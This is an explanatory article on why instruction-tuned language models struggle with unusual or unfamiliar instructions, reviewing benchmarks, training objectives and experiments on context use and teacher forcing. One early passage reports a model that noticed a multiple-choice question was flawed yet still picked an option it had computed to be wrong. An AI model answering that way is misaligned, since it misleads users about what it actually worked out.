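The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 14 points higher than the non-reasoning version in English and 27 points higher in Chinese (70.6% against 43.3%). In English, its lead was largest on instructions to use unusual formatting or make deliberate errors, which conflict most directly with what models usually write. The two versions are separate models, so their training may differ in other ways. However, Zhang and colleagues also tested a single model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning on, off or optional, and it did best with reasoning on.

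Reasoning made Qwen3 much worse at spotting faulty questions. A response from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus suggests how this can happen. Asked for the weight of an empty cup, the model correctly worked out 75 grams, which was not among the options. It noted that something might be wrong with the problem but still chose one of them, 45 grams, as "a reasonable middle value". Whether this counts as disobedience is debatable, since the question didn't tell the model to report errors, and multiple-choice questions normally call for one of the options.

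Other failures in the test have little to do with habit. When asked to write sentences with one, two and three typos, Claude 4 Opus put four in the last one. It could misspell words on purpose but had trouble counting the typos. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was asked to describe 23 high-protein foods without using bullet points and wrote a numbered list. The researchers marked this as a failure, although a user might have accepted it. Scores on the test therefore reflect habit, task difficulty and disagreements over what the instruction meant.

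Farajidizaji and Raina also cite MathIF, an earlier test in which models that were better at mathematical reasoning did not necessarily keep to the user's requirements while solving problems.

The direct version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval among the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, but fifteenth on their own test. For that model at least, we can infer little about how it handles unconventional requirements from its success with ordinary ones. Still, most models seem able to comply. When the team sampled 32 responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. This method overstates what a model can do reliably, because it also rewards lucky responses and mistakes by the judge. But the result fits the previous section's account of base models, in which a suitable response may have a fair probability without being the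 one the model normally writes.

Newer models do better on average. ByteDance Seed, which helped create the test, lists scores between 69.3% and 80.9% for nine models from 2025 and 2026, including 78.9% for its own Seed2.0 Pro. The original study had scores as low as 30%, though it also included much smaller models. The top scores have changed less, since o3 already scored about 76% in both languages.

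### Unfamiliar requirements

An instruction can also be unusual because it sets a requirement that the model has rarely or never practiced, even if it opposes no convention. Developers often create training data from IFEval's 25 types of requirement. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench to test whether skill at following these carries over to new requirements. It has 58 types not in IFEval, each with a program that checks the response. For most of the 300 prompts, the team added one or two of these requirements to an unpublished request from a real chatbot user, and people checked that each requirement suited the request.

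Some of the requirements are simple, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting the response with a verb. Others need careful planning, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet or writing twice as many statements as questions.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of its training.

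| Latest stage of training | IFEval | IFBench | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% | 52.1 |
| Preference optimisation | 81.1% | 25.5% | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 82.4% | 28.9% | 53.5 |

Leading models of the time had the same problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench, while many far smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval. The paper concludes that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's requirements.

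Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the IFBench team deliberately looked for challenging requirements. A model that had never practiced either set would probably still do worse on IFBench. Results for different kinds of requirement suggest that both difficulty and lack of practice matter. After preference optimisation, Tülu 3 met 7.0% of IFBench's requirements about word choice, many of which would be hard for a careful human writer. For requirements about format, it scored 94.2% on IFEval but only 35.2% on IFBench. Some of IFBench's formats are awkward, such as brackets nested five deep, but others are simpler, such as title case and emoji. Lack of practice therefore probably explains a good part of that difference. Nobody has measured how much, which would take old and new requirements of equal difficulty.

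Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table compares several 2026 models on IFBench and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The figures come from the release announcements for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines (July 2026), and Qwen3.8-Max, from Alibaba's Qwen team (August 2026).

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | 63.5% |
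| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.2% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.6% | 82.8% |
| Inkling | 29.7% | 79.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 26.6% | 81.4% |

In late November 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. IFEval scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap between the two tests is now at most 17 points for the models at the top of the list, compared with more than 50 points for Tülu 3.

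The order of the models in the table is odd, though, because Claude Fable 5 has the best score on the exam and nearly the worst on IFBench, while Nemotron 3 Ultra is last on the exam and second on IFBench. Size doesn't explain the order either. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the study that asked models for wrong answers, scores 76.5% on LLM Stats' *IFBench* leaderboard.

One possible reason is that some developers have trained their models harder on requirements that a program can check. Another is that models differ in how they handle conflicts between a useful answer and an odd restriction. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can write a good recipe that repeats "the", or a strange one that obeys the rule, and only the second scores on IFBench. A lower score may therefore partly reflect a preference for useful answers.

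The newer scores are also weaker evidence of generalisation than the 2025 scores were. The requirements and the checking programs have been public for more than a year, and Pyatkin and colleagues released 29 similar requirements for training. A model from 2026 may have been trained on the same requirements or similar ones, so its IFBench score shows how well it meets them but not whether it could do so without that training.

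### Where the habits come from

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on their test to instruction tuning and call the result "cognitive inertia". That explanation is plausible for habits such as lists and code comments. But they tested only finished models, not earlier versions of them, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the habits.

Every stage of training could contribute to this behavior. Web text contains many quiz questions followed by their correct answers. In preference optimization, people or judge models may rate tidy lists more highly. Reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers to math problems, which may make a model more likely to return x when the instruction calls for 2x. Developers may want some of this behavior, since it is useful for a model to avoid stating falsehoods. But a deliberate policy against false answers ought to apply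 in every language, so it is a poor explanation for some of the results. On questions that called for deliberate errors, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0% in English and 26% in Chinese, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58% in English and 95% in Chinese.

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on atomic instructions, meaning simple ones that stand on their own. The models were given multiple-choice questions and told to reply with only the label of the correct option. The labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and nothing else in the question changed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals, while the 32-billion-parameter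 OLMo-2 stayed within 1.2 points.

These failures come more from not giving the label in the required form than from a lack of knowledge. On the same questions, two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family scored about 64% when the labels were numbers and almost zero when they were letters. On a harder, ten-option version of the test, 98.8% of responses were valid labels when the labels were numbers, but only 51.2% were valid when they were letters. Many of the invalid responses were numbers. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, the count of models that gave a valid label more than 80% of the time rose from 7 to 13. Adding three worked examples to the prompt brought no statistically significant improvement.

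The size of the effect depends partly on strict scoring. A response had to match the label exactly, so "B." or "B. Kidney" would count as wrong. Lim and Lim also compressed the models to run them on a single graphics card, tested the largest ones on only 5% of the questions, and left out proprietary models, which may do better. It is also unclear whether habit is the problem, because letters are the usual labels for multiple-choice questions and should have had the advantage.

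They also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, both with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the spread between types of label in only five. The base models were already sensitive to the labels, so instruction tuning did not create this weakness, but it often failed to remove it. The models made some use of the instruction, since deleting it lowered accuracy on MMLU by a further 10.8 points with Roman numerals and 1.9 with numbers.

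The results for Tülu 3 also complicate the case against instruction tuning. After that stage, the model already followed familiar requirements better than unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with the critics' argument. But the gap was just as wide after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so these different objectives did not close it with the data the developers had. Training on a wider range of checkable requirements has since done better.

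Model size is another reason for caution. Farajidizaji and Raina's five models have the same architecture and went through the same kind of training after pretraining, yet their failure rates on RACE-Middle ranged from 98% to 4%. Fitting reference responses, whatever part it played in that training, did not stop the largest model from following a reversed instruction. It could still be an inefficient way to teach the skill if larger models make up for weak teaching, as the previous section suggested. These tests can't rule that out, because none of them involved training the same model on the same data with a different objective.

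## Why might fitting responses fail to teach a model to follow new instructions?

A model can fit its reference responses well and still handle a new instruction badly, for several reasons. If the training examples are at fault, developers can keep the usual loss and write better examples, but this may not be enough if the problem is next-token prediction itself. Experiments that change only the data or only the objective can help distinguish these two causes.

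### When the instruction is redundant

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, each with an instruction and a one-word reference response. In 98% of the examples the instruction asks for the sentiment of the review, and in the other 2% it asks for the opposite. A model that recognizes sentiment perfectly but ignores the instruction can do no better than give the true sentiment a probability of 0.98 and the opposite 0.02. Its average loss is then

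−0.98 log 0.98 − 0.02 log 0.02 = 0.098

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, and one that obeys every instruction has a loss of 0. Reading the review and ignoring the instruction therefore achieves 86% of the possible improvement over guessing. The figure depends heavily on how often the unusual instruction occurs.

| Share of examples that ask for the opposite | Loss when the model ignores the instruction | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
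|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 99% |
| 2% | 0.098 | 86% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 53% |
| 25% | 0.562 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0% |

If the model always writes the more probable word, it gets 98% of the training examples right and every request for the opposite wrong.

The model can still reduce the remaining loss by reading the instruction. Rare examples, at 3.91 nats each, account for 80% of that loss, so a model that trains for long enough will probably learn to tell these two instructions apart. But if reading instructions carefully lowers its training loss only slightly, the model may not become good enough at it to follow new ones. The T5 models that did about as well without task definitions as with them may be an example.

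Instructions can also be redundant for part of a response. In the earlier translation example, the model needs the word "French" to predict "Le", but after "Le petit" it can infer the language from the response itself. Under teacher forcing, most tokens in a long response may therefore provide little practice in using the instruction. A requirement such as a fixed closing phrase directly determines only a few tokens out of perhaps several hundred.

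### Answers the model already knows

Many requests include context, meaning a passage, list or table for the model to use. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the context conflicts with parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in pretraining and stores in its weights. They fine-tuned three base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three common instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during fine-tuning.

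One of their tests uses biographies of 500 real people with some details changed. Another has 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. The third is closer to ordinary instruction following, because the model must finish a famous saying in an unusual way. After "Write a phrase that ends in heavy. Absence makes the heart grow", the right answer is "heavy", but a model that has memorized the saying will tend to write "fonder".

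For every combination of model and dataset, use of the context first rose and then fell. When the team trained Llama-2-7B on the TULU dataset, its accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, math and reading kept rising long afterwards, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the decline. Prompting the model to prioritize the context did not prevent it.

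To find the cause, the team trained Llama-2-7B on different selections of data.

| Training data | Use of the context after the early rise |
|---|---|
| Alpaca | Falls |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals, tested on capitals | Falls |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context (about 30%) | Falls |
| Alpaca without the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context | Barely falls |
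| SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers | Falls |
| SQuAD without the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage | Does not fall |

The second row makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorized the facts that the test contradicts. The third and fifth show that adding a context to every example is not enough, because the model also has to need the context. If an example asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career, a model that already knows the answer can ignore the overview. In the decomposition from the first section, such responses already have a high probability without the context, so the context can add little.

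Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall using a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. An attention head determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Every input consists of a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", and the right answer is always the context. In some training examples, the model learned nothing about the subject in pretraining, so it can predict the answer only by attending to the context. In others, it learned the answer in pretraining, and the subject predicts the answer even better than the context does.

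A training example changes the weights more when the model gives its answer a low probability. At first, the examples with unknown answers have the highest loss, so they dominate training and shift the model's attention to the context. Once the model has learned to copy the context, their loss is low and they change the weights only a little. The examples with known answers then dominate, and because the model can lower their loss a little further by attending to the subject, its attention shifts back. On the test prompt "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital", the probability of Chiang Mai relative to Bangkok therefore rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

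The proof covers only those two steps and assumes, among other things, that unknown answers are at least as common as known ones. A further result, which may matter more in practice, is that the model starts to memorize the unknown answers if training can also change the weights that store facts. An example that at first taught the model to use the context can then stop doing so. In the real Llama model, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, though Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in behavior.

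Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related problem when they tested eight open models that their developers had already tuned. The team hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text and tested whether each model could retrieve it. Most tuned models made more errors than their base versions. Removing the chat template sharply reduced the errors, and some tuned models then did better than their base versions. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but they had apparently learned to give less weight to text that the template marks as the user's.

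Wang and colleagues found that the template shifted attention away from the user's tokens in every model, in the attention heads they examined. When they shifted it back by hand, Llama-2-13B recovered 93.8% of the hidden sentence's keywords, up from 92.1%. It recovered 95.8% without the template, so the correction closed a little less than half of the gap. The correction also slightly lowered the score on a harder reading test that involves arithmetic, which suggests that attention is only part of the explanation.

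They also used attention to estimate how many training examples depend on what the user wrote. They measured the average attention from each response's tokens to the user's text, and counted the example as dependent if it was above 0.6. By this measure, 10% of the examples in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM were dependent. The cutoff is arbitrary, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the WizardLM figure to 34%. Attention is also an imperfect measure of what a model uses.

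Wang and colleagues propose a remedy without changing the loss. They add a special indicator token to the instruction in each dependent example, and a user who wants the model to rely on the supplied text can add the same token to a request. This raised SQuAD scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Recall of the hidden sentence improved much more in some cases. For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, it rose from 34% to 70%, but the same model's rating for general answer quality fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. They warn that the model may also learn to associate the token with other features of the examples that carry it, especially when there are few such examples.

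*Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how this kind of neglect can affect an explicit instruction. The researchers first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, using prompts that included the sentence "Do not include new information beyond the given passages." They then trained it on general instruction data, after removing the examples that came with a context. A judge's score for following open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But on tasks where the model had to write its own sentences, it became worse at following the instruction not to add information. A measure of how well the passages supported its sentences fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The responses had become longer, but the score also fell substantially for short ones.

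A model is sometimes right to resist the context. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), tuned models from three families rejected short, unsupported false statements in the prompt more often than their base versions did. When a coherent passage presented the same kind of falsehood with evidence, both versions accepted it 88% to 100% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that base models are usually at least as susceptible to contradictory claims as tuned ones, though a tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with them 18.1% more than its base version. A user who wrongly believes that Lyon is the capital of France may want to be corrected, but someone who asks for a phrase that ends in "heavy" does not want one that ends in "fonder". The test with sayings and Wu and colleagues' result are therefore better evidence about instruction following than tests with false facts.

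Developers can also influence this behavior through their choice of examples. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained on examples with a context relied more on the context and less on what they had memorized. Developers can also change the loss, as in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which adds a term that directly rewards attention to statements that conflict with the model's knowledge. With this term and a filter for irrelevant text, Qwen3-8B's exact-match score on one set of questions with altered facts rose from 64.2% to 94.3%.

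### The step that teacher forcing hides

Redundancy and prior knowledge make the prompt less useful in training. Teacher forcing can also supply text that gives away most of a task, leaving the model unable to learn the rest. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

The puzzle is a map in which several separate arms lead out from a central point. Each prompt lists the links between points in random order and names the center and a goal at the end of one arm. The response is the path from the center to the goal. For example, a map might have two arms, 4 → 17 → 52 → 8 and 4 → 31 → 9 → 66. If the goal is 66, the right response is "4, 31, 9, 66".

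| Response so far | Next token | How the model can predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | Trace the path backward from 66 to 9 and from 9 to 31 |
| 4, 31 | 9 | Find the link that starts at 31 |
| 4, 31, 9 | 66 | Find the link that starts at 9 |

Only the first step requires planning. A person looking at the whole solution would probably notice that it is the only route back from the goal. But under teacher forcing, the model can predict 9 and 66 without using the goal, because the reference response already shows which arm to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

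Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens. Only the first step is left as a training signal for learning to trace the path backward. Learning this gradually is hard because a mistake at any stage leads to an essentially arbitrary point, so a nearly correct method does no better than guessing. With k candidate operations at each of l stages, a learner may have to search through k^l combinations, which is 100,000 for 10 operations and 5 stages. The formal version of this argument depends on some assumptions about the learner.

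Experiments support the argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and models with a different architecture, Mamba, on up to 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the models were right about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. They had learned the shortcut but not how to choose an arm. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

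Two changes to the training made the puzzle learnable, at least in some cases. One was to reverse the reference responses, so that the model starts at the goal and every step is a simple look-up. This greatly improved accuracy, even for models without any pretraining. The other, which they call teacherless training, hides the reference response from the model. Dummy tokens, written here as $, replace the response so far, and the loss becomes

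L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | I, x, $ … $)

The model must now predict every token of the path from the prompt alone, so it cannot use the shortcut. In most cases it could not even fit the training data. On some of the easier maps, it fit the data and also solved new maps. It learned the path from the end back to the beginning, as one would expect if it was tracing the route from the goal.

Teacherless training suits tasks with only one right response. If several responses are acceptable and the model chooses each token without seeing the others, it may combine the beginning of one response with the end of another. A more common form of multi-token prediction reduces this problem by predicting only a short distance ahead. As Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) explain in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, the model reads the text so far as usual, and several output layers then predict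 the next few tokens in parallel. None of these predictions can use the reference tokens in between.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested teacherless training on tasks with many right answers. In one, the model must name two related items and then the item that connects them, much as a pun about spies and shoes depends on first thinking of "sneakers". After teacherless training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave more answers that were both valid and new, and repeated fewer training examples, than after ordinary next-token training. Next-token prediction still worked on these tasks, and the researchers describe its weakness there as inefficient use of data, in contrast to its near-total failure on the path puzzle.

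Some instructions also require a writer to look ahead. To write a natural sentence that ends in "heavy", a writer needs to think of the ending before choosing the beginning. If the reference is "After an hour in the rain, my coat was wet and heavy", a model that has seen everything except the last word can predict it fairly easily. But it learns less about why to choose a wet coat as the subject when the sentence must end in "heavy". So a model might learn how to finish compliant responses without learning how to begin them. The path puzzle shows that this can happen, but nobody has shown how much it contributes to failures on real instructions.

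The effect may also be smaller in current chatbots, because many write out their reasoning before answering, which would let them trace the path backward first. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results in which otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable by next-token prediction when the training data include the intermediate steps. Ordinary training does not prevent all planning either. Wyatt and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from the internal state of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

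### Errors that accumulate

Critics of next-token prediction often make a different argument about long responses. A model trained with teacher forcing gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, so one mistake may lead to others. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this argument assumes the model has learned to predict the next token accurately. If it has, a program that checks for mistakes and goes back to correct them could fix the response. The failure on the path puzzle is more basic. The model never learned to predict the first step, so checking and going back cannot supply the missing plan. The calculation also treats every departure from the reference as ruining the response, although for most requests a response can differ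 from the reference in many places and still be good.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that long responses need not cause a problem even when one mistake is fatal. They study behavior cloning, in which a learner imitates an expert's recorded actions. Instruction tuning is an example, with tokens as the actions. Earlier analyses gave an error bound that grew with the number of steps, on top of any growth in the total reward at stake. Foster and colleagues prove that with the log loss (the loss used in instruction tuning) this extra growth disappears. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

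J* − J ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

J* is the expert's average total reward, J is the learner's, R is the highest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded examples, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in every situation. The formula does not include the length of the examples.

The learner does not need access to the reward, so one can choose any reward. Suppose a response earns 1 if it follows the instruction and 0 otherwise, and the reference responses always follow it. Then J* and R are both 1, and the left side is the learner's failure rate. With ten times as many examples, the bound would be a tenth as large. Doubling the length of the responses would not change it.

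The proof works because the token losses add up to a loss for the whole response, so a learner that minimizes them finds the policy that makes the complete reference responses most likely. Foster and colleagues then bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a response, rather than adding up separate errors at every position. In their language generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut than those for simulated walking and an Atari game.

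The guarantee holds only if one of the available policies matches the expert exactly and the policies share their weights across positions, as transformers do. If the expert's responses vary at random, as people's do, the bound generally shrinks as 1/√n. The bound is also useless when |Π| is very large. GPT-2 Large has hundreds of millions of weights and can represent so many policies that the bound guarantees nothing with 200,000 examples, so the result does not conflict with the failure on the path puzzle.

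### Several policies fit the same data

Fitting the training data perfectly doesn't determine how a model will respond to instructions outside that data. In the sentiment example, a model could learn to understand each instruction, or it could learn to reverse its answer whenever the word "opposite" appears. Both policies have zero loss if, in training, the word appears in every request for the opposite label and nowhere else. They give different answers to "Give the sentiment, not the opposite", but no term in the loss favors either policy. Which one the model learns depends on other factors, such as what it knew beforehand and which rule is easier to find.

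This could explain the limited success of another remedy that Goyal and colleagues tried. They added questions to the training data whose passages contradict well-known facts, so that answering from memory would be wrong. When they added the equivalent of 10% of Alpaca, the model used the altered biographies much more, but it did no better at finishing sayings in unusual ways. The added examples fit a broad rule, to do what the prompt requires even when it goes against habit. They also fit a narrow rule, to copy the answer from the passage when there is a question about it, and this rule is enough for the biographies. The additions also reduced accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions from 76% to 62%.

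Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a version of this problem that concerns honesty. A model trained on people's answers to questions might learn either to give the answer best supported by its information or to predict what a person would say. The two policies agree on questions that people answer correctly, but they differ when the model has information that the people who wrote the answers lacked. If the training data contain people's mistakes, predicting what people would say has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

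If annotators sometimes exceed a requested word limit, a model trained to imitate them will learn to exceed it about as often. If they always write lists when they give advice, the data are consistent with two policies: always using lists for advice, or using them only when the user leaves the format open. Examples with instructions that forbid lists would distinguish the two, but an ordinary dataset may contain few of them.

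Solving this problem requires examples on which the policies disagree, not more examples of the same kind. Developers therefore have to guess which wrong policies the model might learn. Training on varied prompts can rule out many of these policies at once.

### The data or the objective?

Next-token prediction has a strong theoretical defence. Let p be the true distribution of reference responses given the prompt, and q the distribution that the model has learned. The average loss over all prompts and responses is

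average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The entropy, H(p), measures how unpredictable the reference responses are given the prompt, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), measures how far the model is from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each response the same probability it has in the data. If the reference responses follow their instructions, a model that minimizes the loss will also follow them.

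This argument also holds for models that predict one token at a time. The token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole response, so a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can represent any distribution over responses, including those that require planning. In the sentiment example, if only one example in a thousand contains the opposite instruction, the model has less incentive to read it, but a model with the lowest possible loss still follows every instruction.

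On this argument, redundant instructions are a fault of the data, which developers can correct by pairing the same input with instructions that require different responses. The neglect of context is also mostly a data problem, since removing a quarter of the examples nearly eliminated it without changing the loss function. The objective still contributes, because the log loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident about answers it already gets right. In Goyal and colleagues' analysis, training for this extra confidence shifts the model's attention away from the context late in training.

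The path puzzle is the clearest evidence against the objective. The standard objective has the right optimum there too, but training did not find it. Teacherless training, which hides the reference response from the model's input but keeps the log loss, made the same puzzle learnable on some maps, so the fault lay in teacher forcing rather than the log loss. But reversing the responses, which changes the data, helped on more of the maps.

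When several policies fit equally well, the data are again the main problem, because an objective that scores the same responses to the same prompts cannot rule out any policy that fits them perfectly. A different objective may still change which policy the model finds first, as it did in the puzzle. Which policy it finds matters most for new instructions, where the theoretical defence is weakest because the average loss and Foster and colleagues' bound cover only prompts like those in the training data. The loss has no term for an instruction unlike any of these, so the response depends on how the model generalises from pretraining and from the examples it has seen.

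## Does it help to train on the words of the instruction as well?

The smallest change to the standard objective is to remove the mask on the instruction, so that the model also learns to predict it. This needs no new data and hardly any new code. Researchers have reported gains, some of them large, but these seem to come mostly from less overfitting to the responses. There is little evidence that the models get better at using instructions.

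### A weight for each part

Write z for the whole prompt, meaning I and x together. Chatterjee and colleagues give every prompt token a weight wₚ and every response token a weight wᵣ, both between 0 and 1:

L = −(1/N) [ wₚ Σⱼ log p(zⱼ | z₁ … zⱼ₋₁) + wᵣ Σₜ log p(yₜ | z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

N is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. The weights (0, 1) give the standard masked loss. With (1, 1), every token counts equally, so the model continues its pretraining on instruction data.

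In the earlier example, the instruction "Translate to French: The small dog" has seven tokens, counting the colon. If the model gives them the probabilities 0.001, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05, their losses add up to 20.50. The three tokens of the answer, "Le petit chien", add 0.92, as before.

| Weights (prompt, response) | Prompt's part | Response's part | N | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.31 |
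| (0.2, 1) | 4.10 | 0.92 | 10 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 20.50 | 0.92 | 10 | 2.14 |

The prompt accounts for 96% of the loss on this example with equal weights, and still 82% with a prompt weight of 0.2. Much of that loss can never go away, because no model can predict with certainty what a user will ask.

The extra term also doesn't contain the response, because the model predicts the prompt before it has seen any of y. In theory, a flexible enough model with unlimited data would reach the lowest loss by matching the true distribution of prompts and the true distribution of responses to each prompt, whatever positive weights the two terms have. The extra term therefore doesn't change which responses are ideal. The imaginary model that translates everything into French could become very good at predicting instructions, including how often people ask for French and how often for German, and still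 translate everything into French.

Any benefit must therefore be indirect, through the weights that the model uses both to predict prompts and to write responses. Training on prompts might improve the model's internal representation of them, or it might just make the responses harder to memorize.

### Long prompts and short responses

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested the weights (1, 1), leaving out chat-template tokens, and called this instruction modelling. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B trained on each of seven datasets, most of them small subsets of larger ones. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 1.0, and the last two columns give averages over 18 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities.

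| Training data | Tokens per instruction / response | Win rate, masked | Win rate, unmasked | 18 tests, masked | 18 tests, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 217 / 8 | 4.4% | 9.8% | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Less TyDiQA | 147 / 25 | 5.1% | 10.1% | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Less BBH ICL | 201 / 61 | 36.2% | 44.2% | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 3k | 44 / 68 | 13.4% | 15.1% | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| AlpaGasus Alpaca 5k | 17 / 31 | 16.3% | 19.5% | 45.3 | 47.5 |
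| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 17 / 57 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| LIMA | 42 / 443 | 33.1% | 32.9% | 48.8 | 49.6 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the method works best when instructions are long and responses short. They measure this by relative gain, and their headline figure, an improvement of over 100%, comes from the first row, where the improved model still lost nine comparisons out of ten. In percentage points, the largest gain was on AlpaGasus Dolly 9k, where the responses are more than three times as long as the instructions. The pattern may therefore be partly due to the very low win rates of models trained on eight-token answers.

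They also found larger relative gains with fewer examples. They tested this on samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from a single collection, Tülu 2, chosen so that the instructions were about ten times as long as the responses. But a small dataset does not guarantee a gain. The win rate did not improve with LIMA, the smallest of the seven datasets.

On the 18 tests, removing the mask raised the average score for every dataset, but only the LIMA model beat the untuned base model, which scored 49.3. This suggests that, in most cases, instruction modelling reduced the damage that tuning did to existing abilities.

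Other measurements also suggest that the masked model overfits more. After training on LIMA, the unmasked model had a higher loss than the masked one on the responses it had been trained on (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, its answers to the training prompts overlapped less with the reference answers. Shi and colleagues also compared instruction modelling with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the model's input during training. The noise contains no information about instructions, yet it raised the win rate on six of the seven datasets, and on two of them by more than instruction modelling did.

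A developer can give the prompt a small weight instead of removing the mask completely. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this until January 2024, with a default of 0.01, and OpenAI said that it could stabilize training on short responses. *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) tested ten prompt weights between 0 and 1 with two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca data. The prompt weight had no significant effect with the two versions whose responses were several times as long as the prompts. With the third, which had very short responses, the average score rose and then fell as the weight increased, with an estimated peak at 0.24.

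The best weight for the instruction's words depended on the test. On four tests with multiple-choice questions or short answers, scores were highest with weights between 0.01 and 0.1, though the weight changed them by less than two percentage points. On two tests of longer answers, scores kept rising until the weight was almost 1, and the weight changed them by about 20 points.

Much of that larger effect could come from how the short dataset was made. Examples with long responses were reversed, so that the old response became part of the prompt and the model had to work out the original request. For instance, one prompt contains an answer about South Korea's president, and the reference response is "Who is the President of South Korea?" With the prompt masked, the model is mostly trained to write short requests. Without the mask, it is also trained to write the original long answers, which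 is close to response tuning. We would therefore expect its long answers to improve, so the improvement is little evidence that predicting real instructions helps.

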